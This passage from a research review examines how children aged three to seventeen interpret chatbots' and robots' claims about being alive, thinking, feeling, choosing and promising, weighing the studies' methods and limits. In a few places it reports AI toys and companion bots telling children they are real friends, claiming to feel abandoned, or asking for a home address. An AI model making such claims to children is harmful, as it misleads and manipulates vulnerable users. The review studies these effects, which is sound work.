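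Another part may come from the questions, because young children tend to say yes to yes-or-no questions. Flanagan and colleagues could not rule this out. This tendency can't fully explain preschoolers' answers, since three-quarters of the children in Xu's study did not say that the speaker could see, but it could make the decline look steeper than it is. The children in Flanagan and colleagues' study also came from one university town, and 91% of their main caregivers had degrees.

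One six-year-old's explanation suggests that these results may not apply to newer products. Asked why Alexa couldn't get upset, the child said, "I tried it before but she's like 'I'm not sure about that'." This was a sensible test, but it could easily give the opposite result on Miko 3, which sometimes said that it would be sad if a tester left. If children learn from the failures of older devices that machines don't feel, they may learn it later, or less firmly, from chatbots that always have a suitable reply.

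### Young children and chatbots built on language models

Few studies have put comparable questions to young children about a chatbot built on a large language model. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) put them to 23 American children aged five and six. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, appeared on screen as a red panda called Fluffo. Each child made up stories with Fluffo, with a parent, and finally with both. A researcher checked every reply before Fluffo spoke it. Most of the children had used smart speakers, but only two had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

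Afterwards the children answered yes-or-no questions about Fluffo and about their parent, five for each kind of ability.

| Ability | Fluffo (out of 5) | Parent (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing, understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |
| Seeing, hearing and other senses | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Imagining, pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Emotions | 3.57 | 4.86 |

Children rated their parents higher on everything, so they weren't treating Fluffo as a person, though Fluffo's scores were still high for software. The gap between chatbot and parent was smallest for knowing and largest for emotions, as one would expect from the smart-speaker studies.

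The questionnaire comes from *A Robot Is Not Worth Another* (Manzi, Peretti and colleagues, 2020), which used it with Italian children aged five, seven and nine. Each child looked at pictures of a person and one robot, either Nao or the more mechanical Robovie. On average, the children gave the robots 2.7 out of 5 for each kind of ability and the person 4.6. Five-year-olds gave the robots higher scores than seven- and nine-year-olds did, and the two older groups did not reliably differ. This would fit a decline in scores mostly before age seven, although Flanagan and colleagues' results neither support nor rule that out.

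Language models may make children see more of a mind in a machine, but comparing Fluffo's scores with the robots' can't establish this because the two studies differ in too many ways. The Italian sample was older on average and saw only pictures, while the American children had spent time telling stories with an animated panda that knew their names. Kim and colleagues did not test a less humanlike chatbot for comparison.

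Kim and colleagues dropped the questions about desires and intentions from the Fluffo results because more than half of the children had incomplete answers to them. This is unfortunate, because in Manzi and colleagues' study children agreed more readily that robots had wants and intentions than that they had senses or emotions. The Fluffo results therefore can't be used to estimate how five-year-olds would interpret "I want to help you".

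### What the brain imaging can and cannot show

Kim and colleagues also recorded activity at the front of the brain with functional near-infrared spectroscopy, in which a cap shines light through the scalp to measure changes in blood oxygen. They were especially interested in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is active when people think about what someone else knows or intends.

On the right side of this area, children who attributed more senses to Fluffo showed more activity while alone with it (a correlation of 0.68). When a parent joined in, the same children tended to show less (−0.66). Kim and colleagues suggest that children who think a chatbot can see and hear them work harder to figure out what it is thinking, and that a parent's presence makes this easier. Children who showed more activity while alone with Fluffo also reported feeling more scared at the end.

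This hypothesis is interesting, but 18 usable recordings provide little support for it. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9. The researchers examined four brain areas and four kinds of attribution, and the pattern they report involves one of each, although it survived their correction for testing several areas. They also measured activity in each session relative to the average of all three, so a higher value in one session means a lower value in another. The two correlations are therefore partly the same result.

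Another problem is that the session with both Fluffo and a parent always came last, so the children may have been calmer because they were already used to Fluffo. Fear was rated once, at the end, and averaged only 1.27 on a scale that starts at 1, so a few uneasy children could have produced the whole association.

Even the questionnaire averages are imprecise. Fluffo's 3.57 for emotions could reflect a true average between about 2.9 and 4.3 among similar children. All of the children in the study were White, and most had highly educated parents. The study gives reasonable grounds for thinking that some five-year-olds attribute substantial mental abilities to a chatbot, but it doesn't justify telling parents that sitting beside a child changes the child's brain response.

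### Teenagers

Surveys of teenagers are much larger but less detailed. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) describes a representative survey of 1,009 British teenagers aged 13 to 18. The survey counted ChatGPT and 30 other applications as possible companions, a far broader definition than the Australian survey by Herbert and colleagues used. In the British survey, 56% believed that AI companions can think or understand, and 77% said it was false that AI companions can feel.

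These percentages overlap, so at least a third of the teenagers must believe that a companion can think or understand but can't feel. However, the question about thinking is vague, because a teenager who agrees that a chatbot can "think or understand" might mean that it has thoughts, or only that it gets the point of a question.

American teenagers gave similar answers in late 2024. Pan, Xu and Ward, in *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*, asked 487 people aged 13 to 19 to rate AI and humans from 0 to 10. AI averaged 4.63 and humans 8.41 for the ability to plan and act on purpose. AI averaged 2.71 and humans 8.69 for the ability to feel emotions, sensations and drives. At least half the teenagers gave AI a 0 or 1 for feeling, so a minority with much higher ratings must have raised the average.

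Ratings of AI did not change between ages 13 and 19. Teenagers who used AI more rated it higher on both abilities, but Pan and colleagues could not tell whether use changes beliefs or beliefs encourage use. They also counted unlocking a phone with a face or fingerprint as AI use, so their measure is a poor guide to how much teenagers talk to chatbots.

In these studies, belief that the machine thinks is less common at eleven than at younger ages or at thirteen. The rise at thirteen is more likely due to a change in the machines than to the children's age. The eleven-year-olds judged Alexa from a short video, while the British teenagers judged chatbots that can discuss their homework and their friends. Estimates based on Alexa therefore probably understate how many children aged nine to twelve believe a chatbot can think, and perhaps how many believe it can feel. Jayathilake and Ma's review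 includes many chatbot studies of this age group, but it counts studies rather than children, so it can't supply the missing percentages.

### Estimates by age

The estimates below are for a chatbot that talks but has no humanlike body. For a toy with a face and limbs, it is safer to assume that more children will think it can feel. "Moderate" evidence means at least two studies broadly agree, or one large survey asked the question directly. "Weak" evidence means the estimate relies on small or conflicting studies, on older devices that may be a poor guide, or on inference from other ages. No estimate has strong support, because none of these studies asked a large sample of children all three questions about a chatbot built on a large language model.

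| Age | Is it alive? | Does it think? | Does it feel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 | Most say no. Some three-year-olds call it a person, and some children place it in between. **Moderate** | Most say yes: it is smart and it remembers. **Moderate** | Perhaps two in three say yes. **Weak** |
| 6–8 | Nearly all say no. **Moderate** | Most say yes, but to a lesser degree than younger children. **Moderate** | Children are divided or unsure. **Weak** |
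| 9–12 | Nearly all say no, and many can explain that people built and programmed it. **Moderate** | Many say it is smart, but attributed only a little thinking to Alexa. Expect more for newer chatbots. **Weak** | Most probably say no, with some unsure. **Weak** |
| 13–17 | Almost certainly no, though neither survey reports asking. **Weak** | Just over half say it can think or understand. **Moderate** | About three in four say no. **Moderate** |

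## Telling belief from pretence in what children say and do

Perhaps two in three preschoolers will say that a chatbot has feelings, but some of them may be pretending. A child can also say that a doll is sad, and few adults would conclude that the child believes it.

Children's questions are just as hard to interpret. *Children's Mental Models of Generative Visual and Text Based AI Models* (2024) lists some of the questions children typed into ChatGPT when researchers let them ask three each. Seven-year-olds asked how fast a peregrine falcon can fly, "Are you alive?" and "What's your favorite food?" A child who asks about food may believe that ChatGPT eats, may be pretending that it does, or may want to see what it will say. The difference matters because the reply "I love pizza" would mislead a child who believes, continue the game for a child who is pretending, and show a child who is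 testing that the product makes things up.

### Four explanations

The oldest explanation is that children mean what they say. In the 1920s, the psychologist Jean Piaget reported that young children credited the sun, the clouds and other moving things with life and purpose. He called this animism and thought that children gradually outgrew it. Later psychologists found that preschoolers know more about the difference between living things and objects than Piaget supposed, but chatbots have renewed the worry that children confuse the two. *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn* (Kitson, 2026) reports interviews with parents whose children are convinced that there is a person inside the computer or phone. In it, the psychologist Sherry Turkle warns that AI is affecting "basic childhood processes of distinguishing people from inanimate objects." The interviews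 suggest that some children believe this, but they don't show how many do, and parents can mistake pretend play for belief.

In *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Turkle also worries about "pretend empathy", a performance of care that people accept in place of the real thing. This concern doesn't depend on false belief, because a child who knows that a chatbot is a machine could still come to prefer it to people.

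Another explanation is that children put these machines in a new category, an idea of Peter Kahn's that Xu used to interpret preschoolers' answers. Kahn, Rachel Severson and colleagues describe the category as artifacts that seem to think and feel, can be friends and may deserve fair treatment. Lauren Girouard-Hallam and Judith Danovitch apply the idea to voice assistants, which a child may call intelligent while denying that they breathe. On this view, the child sincerely thinks the assistant has some features of a person and some of an object, and is neither confused nor pretending.

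Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, reply that nobody needs a new category, because people already know how to deal with puppets. Kermit the Frog is a piece of cloth, a puppet in the shape of a frog, and a character who can be cheerful or upset. People distinguish these three without effort, and Clark and Fischer think people treat social robots and assistants such as Alexa the same way. They describe a Danish woman who raised her glass and answered "Cheers" to a robot serving drinks, then talked to her friends in Danish while still looking at it. Doing that to an English-speaking waiter would have been rude. In their terms, she *engaged* with the character while *appreciating* that it was only a depiction.

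Children begin to develop this skill early. By two they use dolls as characters, and by three or four they can alternate between directing a game ("Pretend I'm a witch") and acting in it. But Clark and Fischer also cite research in which children did not separate fictional worlds as adults do until seven or later, and they do not settle what children understand about robots at each age. A four-year-old may well start a game with a talking toy without a firm idea of what is pretend.

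Clifford Nass and colleagues offered an explanation that requires neither belief nor pretence. They proposed that speech and turn-taking trigger habits people learned with other people, whatever they believe about the machine. Researchers call this approach "computers as social actors". In experiments published in 1994, adults praised a tutoring computer more warmly when that computer asked for their opinion, much as people are kinder about someone's work to their face. In a later experiment, people thought a computer with a male voice knew more about technology than about romance, and one with a female voice knew more about romance. Ryokai and colleagues (2003) saw similar behaviour in five-year-olds making up stories with Sam, a virtual child whose replies came from a hidden person. The children looked at Sam when asking questions, told it when it was its turn and offered it help.

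The table shows what each explanation predicts. Some entries are inferences, because supporters of these explanations have not spelled out every case.

| Explanation | Asked whether it really has feelings | When it breaks down | After weeks of use | When the game is over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal belief | The child says yes and sticks to it | The child thinks it is ill or asleep and may worry | Personal talk continues or grows, as in a friendship | The child still cares how it is |
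| New category | The child gives a mixed answer, such as "sort of" | The child mixes explanations, such as tired and out of battery | The mixed view lasts, and attachment may grow | Some concern remains, but less than for a person |
| Depicted character | The child says no, unless still playing | The child switches from the character to the machine | Play lasts for as long as it is fun | The child treats it as an object |
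| Automatic response | The child says no, and may deny having been polite to it | Social behaviour fades when the speech stops | Politeness lasts for as long as the machine talks like a person | The child forgets it until it speaks again |

### What children say when asked directly

In 2012, Kahn and colleagues asked children direct questions about Robovie, a humanoid robot 120 cm tall. Ninety children and teenagers aged 9 to 15 spent 15 minutes with it and then answered 40 questions. According to Clark and Fischer, 60% said that Robovie had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it, so at least about half must have said both. Asked whether it was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no, and 38% would not choose. One participant called it "half living, half not".

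These answers look like strong support for a new category, but Clark and Fischer think they are ambiguous because the name "Robovie" can refer to the machine or to the character. A shop can sell the machine, and the character can have feelings, so a participant who said yes to both questions may have been thinking of the machine for one and the character for the other. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch disagree, and the figures don't show who is right. The figures do make it unlikely that many participants took Robovie for a man, since few people would agree that a man was for sale.

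Ori Friedman and Arber Tasimi raise a more basic objection in their commentary on the depiction account. People buy and sell dogs without thinking dogs are depictions, so someone who agrees to sell a robot may still believe it is a real agent with a limited mind and few rights. Someone who gives a robot blunt orders may believe this too, since some owners talk to their dogs that way.

Clark and Fischer cite the Robovie experiment as one in which people suspected that a hidden person was operating the robot. A participant who suspected this could truthfully say that whoever was talking had feelings.

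In *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) respond to their critics and suggest a better interview question. In an earlier study, people rated how far various gadgets, including a pillow that gives hugs, had "a mind of its own". Clark and Fischer think the raters were speaking metaphorically and would have said no if asked whether the pillow *really*, *actually* or *literally* had one. This question is a sensible addition to any interview, but they give no results from children. A "yes" would also be ambiguous, because a child who is still playing may answer for the character.

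Children's habits of play don't help much in telling belief from pretence either. Severson and Woodard (2018) found that children who engaged in more role play were more willing to attribute human qualities to animals and artifacts. Perhaps they were answering playfully, but children with vivid imaginations may also find it easier to believe that a machine has a mind.

Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots *are* depictions and sometimes that people *see* them as depictions. The first claim could be true even if every five-year-old believed the character was real, so only the second helps predict what a child will think of a chatbot's statement.

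### When the machine breaks down

A breakdown should be a good test of whether children believe or are pretending, because the character disappears and leaves only a machine. Clark and Fischer compare it to a play in which an actor forgets a line or the scenery falls over, and the audience suddenly notices the stage. But when a robot stops working, people may decide either that the character has fallen asleep or that the battery has died, and they may change their minds a minute later.

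The explanations in Jayathilake and Ma's review are hard to interpret because children who said that a silent chatbot was tired or scared may have believed it or may have been keeping the story going. What the child did next would be more informative. A child who looks for the charger has at least thought of the machine, while one who whispers so as not to wake it could be either believing or pretending.

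Two experiments compared how children react when a machine or a person misunderstands them. Gampe and colleagues (2023) had five- and six-year-olds play a treasure hunt with either a voice assistant or a human partner that made planned mistakes. After a mistake, children were less likely to keep talking to the assistant than to the person. Li and colleagues (2024) let mistakes happen naturally while children aged four to eight told stories with a person or a generative AI chatbot. The children made fewer attempts to correct the chatbot, and often went along with what it thought they had said. Those who saw it as more similar to themselves tried harder to correct it.

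Both results count against the idea that children take a machine for another person. They don't rule out that children believe it has a lesser mind, because a child can think a listener is real but not very bright. Children may also have learned from older devices that repeating themselves rarely helps. If so, they may correct newer chatbots more often as the chatbots get better at understanding them, without changing their minds about what a chatbot is.

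### How children's questions change over weeks

When Lovato and colleagues (2019) recorded children aged five and six using Google Assistant, most wanted facts, but some asked how old it was or what its favourite colour was. Tracking such questions over time could show whether they express belief. Children who think they are making a friend might ask more personal questions as they get to know it, while those trying out a novelty should ask fewer.

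Children ask fewer personal questions over time. Kanda and colleagues (2007) placed a social robot with elementary-school children for two months. The children asked many questions about its feelings and background at first, then fewer. Oh, Zhang and Xu (2025) recorded a few dozen children aged eight to ten using a chatbot built on generative AI. The children started with questions such as "Do you go to school?" and gradually moved towards requests for information and help.

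This is the best evidence that many early questions are play or testing, and it comes from both an older robot and a newer chatbot, but the children may have stopped asking for other reasons. A child who believed what the chatbot said about school would have just as little reason to ask again, as people ask a new classmate's age only once. The children may also have found the answers dull, or discovered that the chatbot was good at homework. Neither pattern of questions shows what a child believes in week eight. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same children directly at the start and at the end.

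The decline in personal questions also doesn't mean that children become less attached. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch think that children who spend more time with voice assistants become more likely to see them as companions who care. Their evidence comes partly from parents' reports of one-sided friendships, so it has its own weaknesses. Still, the same child could grow more attached to an assistant and ask it fewer personal questions, since old friends don't often ask each other things like their favourite colour.

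Clark and Fischer's best evidence that responses to robots aren't purely automatic is that people differ in whether they respond at all. In the Robovie experiment, 97% of participants returned the robot's greeting and shook its hand. Only 78% of people returned a robot's greeting in the lobby of a Danish concert hall, and 40% returned a robotic wheelchair's greeting in a laboratory. The settings and ages differed, so the figures don't measure willingness to pretend, but they do show that some people don't return a machine's greeting.

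People do seem to make some responses without intending to. Frank Förster and colleagues describe an adult who was teaching words to Deechee, a childlike robot. He had decided to use only short, machine-friendly phrases, and did so until Deechee copied "done" from his "well done". He then corrected it as one might correct a toddler, saying, "No, I say well done, you don't say done." A child's "thank you" to a chatbot could be the same kind of slip, in which case it wouldn't be evidence of belief or pretence.

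### When the game is over

Children who pretend to eat plastic fruit don't bite it. Friedman and Tasimi use this example to explain that people normally recognise pretence when the player holds back from doing what the real thing would call for. Talking is nearly all anyone can do with a chatbot, so someone who is pretending has little to hold back from.

Children's later behaviour may be more useful evidence. Newhart and colleagues (2016) studied telepresence robots, which let a pupil at home see, hear and talk to the class. Classmates treated the robot as the pupil until the pupil appeared in person. This fits the depiction account well, because the robot stood for the pupil only while the pupil was absent.

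The classmates were not wrong to talk to the robot as a pupil, since a real pupil was answering. They may have thought of it much as people think of a telephone. The finding shows how quickly children can change the way they treat a machine, but not what they would believe about a chatbot with nobody at the other end. No pupil ever arrives to take the chatbot's place, so the child gets no signal from the situation that the game has ended.

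Friedman and Tasimi think that what a child does after a game ends is better evidence of belief than of pretence. If the child keeps worrying about the machine for its own sake, that suggests the child believes it is a real agent. If the child walks away, the child may have seen the machine as a depiction all along, or may have believed it was a real agent but not cared much about it.

### Why pretending can still lead to attachment and obedience

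A child who is only playing may still be harmed, because feelings about fiction are real feelings. Clark and Fischer cite an experiment in which 150 students watched five minutes of the film *Steel Magnolias* and about 20% of them cried, although none of them can have thought that the actress had really lost her daughter. In an online forum, owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, called it a pal and part of the family, yet 75% of the forum's messages also used words such as "battery", "toy" or "computer".

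Logan and colleagues (2019) had patients aged three to ten in a children's hospital play with Huggable, a robot bear that a specialist secretly controlled. The children expressed more joy and less sadness with a moving bear, in the room or on video, than with one that stayed still. Clark and Fischer attribute this to the character, but the children may simply have found a moving toy more fun.

Surveys of attachment therefore can't measure how many children believe what they say about chatbots. *Me Myself AI* (Internet Matters, 2025) reports that 35% of children who had used chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among vulnerable children. A child could give that answer under any of the four explanations. The report also found that 12% of children who use chatbots do so because they have nobody else to talk to, and such a child may have good reason to keep up the pretence.

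Another reason children may obey a robot or chatbot even while pretending is that, unlike a film character, it interacts with them in the real world, so its requests have real consequences. When the robot in Denmark said "Take your drink please," the woman took a real glass of water. A toy bear can ask for a real home address during a pretend tea party. Children may also obey because they assume, correctly, that a company or school is behind the character.

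Children also carry facts from pretence into what they believe. Amanda Haber and Kathleen Corriveau object to the comparison with toys because young children learn new words from robots and prefer robots that have been accurate. A child who thinks of a talking penguin as a character may still believe what it says about penguins.

Tom Roberts, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, made a similar case about chatbots in a 2026 paper, summarised in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*. He argues that people who talk to a chatbot often make believe that it has thoughts and experiences, as they do with a character in a novel, except that this character answers them and can discuss today's news. This would explain why they grow fond of it yet have few qualms about erasing its memory. He also warns that a likeable character may persuade people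 of false claims.

The paper is a philosophical argument with no participants, so it cannot establish the summary's claim that users feel "zero moral guilt". This is even less safe to assume of children. Some of the Character AI bots that ParentsTogether Action tested claimed to feel abandoned while the child was away, which encourages the worry that Roberts thinks people don't have.

### Signs of belief and signs of play

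An observer who can watch a child or ask a few questions can look for the signs below, though each fails in some cases.

| Sign | What it suggests | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The child gives stage directions, such as "Pretend it's asleep" | Play | Many children play without announcing it, so silence doesn't suggest belief |
| The child offers imaginary food but keeps the real biscuit | Play | The child may believe that the machine has feelings but can't eat |
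| The child mentions the battery, or talks about the machine in front of it | Knowledge that it is a machine | The child may sincerely think that a machine can have feelings |
| The child says that it *really* has feelings | Belief | Young children tend to say yes, and some may still be playing |
| The child worries about it long after switching it off | Belief | Children also worry about story characters, or about having broken something expensive |

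Two signs together are better evidence of belief or pretence than either alone. A child who says a toy is really sad and later asks at bedtime whether it is lonely probably believes something close to that, while a child who laughs, says the toy is sad and drops it in a box probably doesn't.

The signs that separate belief from pretence are least reliable when the chatbot denies that the game is pretend. A child decides what a doll says and can always declare that it was pretend, but a chatbot produces its own replies, which may contradict the child. The toy Bondu told a tester, "I'm real as your friend." A child who began by pretending that Bondu was a friend might take that as part of the story or as a fact about the toy. An observer who watched only the first few minutes would record play in either case.

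## Predicting how children read statements about goals, choices and promises

A child has to work out what the toy Bondu's sentences mean, whether the child believes the toy or plays along with it. For example, the child has to judge whether Bondu will play if it says it wants to, and whether it is making its own decision if it won't answer. Children learn to answer such questions about people first, and most of the evidence, especially on promises, is about people.

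### "I want to"

Babies can distinguish what someone is trying to do from what happens. *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* (Flanagan and Kushnir, 2022) reviews experiments in which ten-month-olds worked out a person's goal even though the person failed to reach it. In their second year, toddlers help people finish what they were trying to do.

Wanting and intending are harder to separate, because people usually intend to do what they want. They differ when someone wants a biscuit but decides not to eat it. In experiments that Flanagan and Kushnir describe, four-year-olds tended to say that a person could not choose to resist a tempting food or overcome a strong fear. By six or seven, children generally accept that people can weigh one want against another. So a four-year-old who hears a person say "I want to help you" will probably expect help, while a seven-year-old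 can understand that the person may want to help and still decide not to.

Children also take years to distinguish intention from result when they judge what people say. Five-year-olds often judge a speaker by whether the promised outcome happened. Somewhat later, they begin to excuse a speaker who meant to keep a commitment but couldn't. *Children's selective trust in promises* (Isella, Kanngiesser and Tomasello, 2019) puts this change at six, while *Young children mostly keep, and expect others to keep, their promises* (Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello, 2017) puts it at seven. Both papers rely partly on the same 1988 experiment, so the exact age is uncertain.

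Researchers have looked less closely at how children understand a machine's wants. Flanagan and Kushnir report that 18-month-olds were more likely to follow a robot's gaze if they had seen the robot respond to other people, which suggests that even toddlers look for signs that a machine is acting on its own. Children in Manzi and colleagues' study readily credited robots with wants and intentions, but the questionnaire treated the two as one kind of ability, so it can't show whether a child thinks a robot could want one thing and intend another.

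Children under about six will therefore probably hear a chatbot's "I want to help you" as "I will help you," though this is an inference. Older children's expectations depend on whether they think the chatbot has any choice.

### "I chose to" and "I won't"

Four-year-olds know that people can choose some actions and not others, but they see fewer actions as choices than adults do. They tend to say that a person has to follow social and moral rules. Older children see following a rule as a decision that the person is responsible for. When children say that someone had a choice, 84% of their explanations mention something else the person could have done, and only 4% mention freedom in general. A chatbot's "I chose this story" will probably make more sense to a child who knows which other stories it could have chosen.

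In *Constrained Choice*, Flanagan, Rottman and Howard (2021) tested whether children aged five to seven think a robot can choose, and compared their answers with those of adults. The same researchers describe the procedure in detail in *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?*, a report on an earlier version with 32 children. Each child watched videos of either a boy, Billy, or a 35 cm toy robot, Robovie. The narrator said that Robovie played science games because its programming made it do so, and that Billy played them because his parents were scientists. The child then saw a science game and a history game, predicted which one the character would play, and said whether the character "chose to" or "had to" play it.

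| Situation | Prediction for the boy | Prediction for the robot | "Chose to" or "had to"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing prevents the science game | Science | Science | Divided, for both |
| The science game would upset another child | History | Divided | Divided, for both |
| The science game is broken | History | History | Mostly "had to", for both |

The researchers concluded that children credited the robot and the boy with a similar ability to choose. This doesn't show that children think robots are free, because the children were divided about whether even the boy, Billy, had chosen the science game when nothing prevented it. The samples were also too small to rule out a moderate difference between the boy and the robot.

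Nearly all of the children expected the robot to abandon a broken game, although its programming had always made it play that game. In the larger study, adults did not expect this. Adults expected the human child, but not the robot, to change games to avoid upsetting someone. About half of the children expected the robot to do so too. A five-year-old may therefore think a chatbot will depart from its programming out of kindness.

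As children get older, they become less likely to believe that a device can choose what it does. Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir told children that Alexa, Roomba and Nao had each been programmed to do one thing, such as answer science questions, and asked whether the device could choose to do another, such as answer history questions. Children aged four to seven were more likely to say yes than those aged eight to eleven, who more often said that the programming left the device no choice.

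Over the same years, children come to believe that people have *more* choice. A four-year-old may think that a person can't resist a biscuit but that Alexa can ignore its programming, while a ten-year-old may think the opposite. However, Flanagan and Kushnir knew of no research on what children understand by "programming", so a young child who says that Alexa can go against it may not know what that would involve. The researchers also warn that the age difference comes from comparing children of different ages at one time, so children who grow up with more capable machines may not stop believing that machines can ignore their programming.

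Children's beliefs also depend on who seems to be in control. Chernyak and Gary (2016) showed five- and seven-year-olds a robot dog that either moved by itself or had a remote control. Children attributed more feelings and physical sensations to the independent dog, and were more concerned about it being harmed. Zaga and colleagues (2017) found that children aged eight to twelve thought a ball-shaped robot more lifelike when it moved in response to their own movements. Neither study measured whether children believed the robot could make choices. But a chatbot responds to the child with nobody visibly controlling it, so children will probably see it as more like the independent dog than the remote-controlled one.

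Surveys can make children's belief that machines make choices look more certain than it is. The University of Edinburgh's *Children may overestimate smart speakers' abilities, study finds* (2024) reports that about two in three pupils thought smart speakers "might have feelings or could make decisions for them". The figure combines feelings with decisions, and making decisions for a child could mean something as minor as picking a song.

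Children can understand from a refusal what will happen without understanding why. Even three-year-olds know that a person who says "I won't" is less likely to do something than one who says "I might". But a person may refuse because they dislike something, because a rule forbids it or because it is impossible. *The Role of Alternatives in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices*, a study of how children aged 5 to 12 judge other people, starts from the idea that a restriction may become less noticeable if it never changes. If so, a child who sees someone take the only available option may conclude that the person prefers it.

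Chatbot refusals are probably an example of this, because most children never see a version of the chatbot without the restriction. When a toy says "I don't want to talk about that", a child under about eight may well take this as the toy's own preference, while a ten-year-old is more likely to attribute it to programming. Both predictions are inferences, since the experiments with machines covered games and questions rather than refusals.

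### "I promise"

A promise commits the speaker to a future action that the listener wants, while "I will" can express a commitment, an intention or only a prediction. In the 1980s, the psychologist Janet Astington tested when children learn these differences, and her results suggest that it takes them until their teens. *Young children's understanding that promising guarantees performance* (Lyon and Evans, 2013) reviews her experiments.

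In one study, children heard either "the girl is promising to feed the dog" or "the girl is feeding the dog" and chose between a picture of the girl talking to an adult and a picture of her feeding the dog. Five-year-olds did not reliably tell the two sentences apart, and some seven-year-olds had trouble too. In another study, characters said "I promise" about their own actions or about events they could only predict. When the event failed to happen, most children did not judge the two kinds of speaker differently until age seven. Most were thirteen before they denied that the prediction was a promise and understood that a broken promise is still a promise.

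Maas and Abbeduto (1998), in *Young children's understanding of promising*, suspected that Astington's procedure had made five-year-olds look less capable than they were. They tried several variations with 32 children but got the same pattern of results.

Lyon and Evans agree that young children misunderstand promises, but think the children overestimate how binding a promise is. A child who says that a broken promise was never a promise seems to assume that real promises come true. One objection is that until about eight, children seldom give a promise as a reason for doing something or use the word "promise" to reassure someone. Lyon and Evans reply that the tasks used to test this may have been too hard to reveal what younger children knew.

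In a simpler test, 102 children aged three to six heard two characters each talk about putting a toy in a box, then guessed which box had the toy. Children trusted "I will" over "I might" at three, but did not reliably trust "I promise" over "I might" until four. When one character said "I will" and the other said "I promise", three-year-olds favoured "I will", and only six-year-olds reliably favoured "I promise". A second study tested children whom the authorities had removed from their parents because of maltreatment. These children showed the same pattern at later ages, apparently because their vocabulary developed more slowly.

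Preschoolers hold others to their promises, even if they can't explain the rules. Kanngiesser and colleagues had three- and five-year-olds help a puppet retrieve stickers that only the puppet could reach. The puppet promised half of the children that it would share the stickers, but later told every child that it would keep them all. Five of the 20 three-year-olds and ten of the 20 five-year-olds who had heard the promise mentioned it or the duty to keep it, with remarks such as "You promised it to me." None of the other children did, although they complained roughly as often. The researchers had excluded children who were too shy or unmotivated to correct the puppet in a warm-up game, so these counts are better evidence of what outspoken children understand than of how often children in general would object.

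Medical Xpress' *Children as young as 3 to 5 recognize broken promises* (2023) describes a study by Leon Li and Michael Tomasello in which 64 children aged three and five recognised that some reasons for breaking a promise are better than others. *Young children's understanding of justifications for breaking a promise* (Kanngiesser, Mammen and Tomasello, 2021) reports an experiment on how children justify breaking their own promises. Three-year-olds mostly cited something that had just happened, while five-year-olds also mentioned social rules.

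A broken promise can change how a child treats the speaker. Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, found that whether a person kept commitments affected three- and four-year-olds' willingness to wait for and share with that person, but not their willingness to learn from them. Children seem to find it harder to use a promise made to someone else as a guide. In Isella and colleagues' study, three-year-olds saw one puppet keep a promise to a third character and another puppet break one, then chose at random between the two puppets' offers of help. Six-year-olds preferred the puppet that had kept its promise, and five-year-olds did so when the promise had been to help someone.

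The speakers in all these experiments were people, story characters or puppets, so any conclusion about how children interpret a chatbot's promises is an inference. The puppet results make that inference more reasonable, because children expected a puppet to keep its word when it spoke to them directly. But an adult operated the puppet, and some children may have been objecting to her behaviour or joining in a game.

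The most useful inference is that children under seven may treat a chatbot's friendly prediction much as they would treat a promise, even if it doesn't contain the word "promise". When a chatbot says "We'll have so much fun tomorrow!", adults take it as a prediction, but these children may blame the chatbot if tomorrow's chat doesn't happen. Replacing "I promise I'll be here" with "I'll be here" may therefore do little to lower a young child's expectations, and could even raise a three-year-old's.

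### What two smart speakers know

Unlike a person who says "I'll remember that", a smart speaker that says it may share the information with other speakers in the house. *Theory of AI Mind* (Dietz, Outa and colleagues, 2023) used a version of the false-belief test to examine whether adults and children understand this.

Participants watched a man called Scotty tell a smart speaker in his office, called Paisia, that his favourite song was "The Wheels on the Bus". The speaker said it would remember this and played the song. Scotty then went to the dining room and told a second speaker, also called Paisia, that his favourite was "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". He then returned to the office and asked the first speaker to play his favourite song. Other participants watched the same scenes with two women named Paisia instead of the speakers. The right answer for the women is the old song, because the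 first woman hasn't heard about the new one, whereas two connected speakers would both have the new information.

Most of the 57 adults expected the first woman to play the old song but the first speaker to play the new one. The 131 children, aged three to eight, instead treated the speakers like the women. By age five, they expected each speaker to know only what Scotty had told it, even though both speakers had the same voice.

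The younger children were more likely to choose the new song, as adults did for the speakers, but this does not mean that they understood the technology better. Three-year-olds would expect anyone who had been in the office to know about the new song, just as they expect Maxi to know where his chocolate is. Among the oldest children, answers about the speakers began to vary with whether the family had several connected speakers, but the effect of owning them was not statistically reliable.

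The script never mentioned that the speakers were connected. Some children may not have known that speakers can share information, and might have answered correctly if told. The experiment therefore shows what children assume by default, and they will rely on the same assumptions at home if nobody explains how the product works.

Children's assumptions about a toy's memory affect how they interpret "I remember you." A child of five to eight will probably expect a toy that heard a story to remember it, and a new toy of the same kind not to know it. Either expectation can be wrong. A product with little memory, such as Miko 3, may forget the child by the next chat, while a company that stores memories in an account can load them into a replacement toy.

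"I won't tell anyone" is riskier. A child who thinks of the chatbot as a single listener will take this to mean that the secret stays between the two of them. But the product may send the child's words to a company's computers, show them to a parent or make them available on another device, none of which the child would count as the chatbot "telling" anybody. Flanagan and Kushnir cite research in which preschoolers shared secrets with a robot, so the situation is realistic. However, no child in Dietz and colleagues' experiment had to decide whether to tell a secret, so we can only infer how thinking of the chatbot as a single listener affects what children disclose.

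### Whose goal is it?

A toy may say "I want to keep talking" because its maker earns money from subscriptions. To suspect this, a child has to know that people made the toy and that what those people want may differ from what the toy says it wants.

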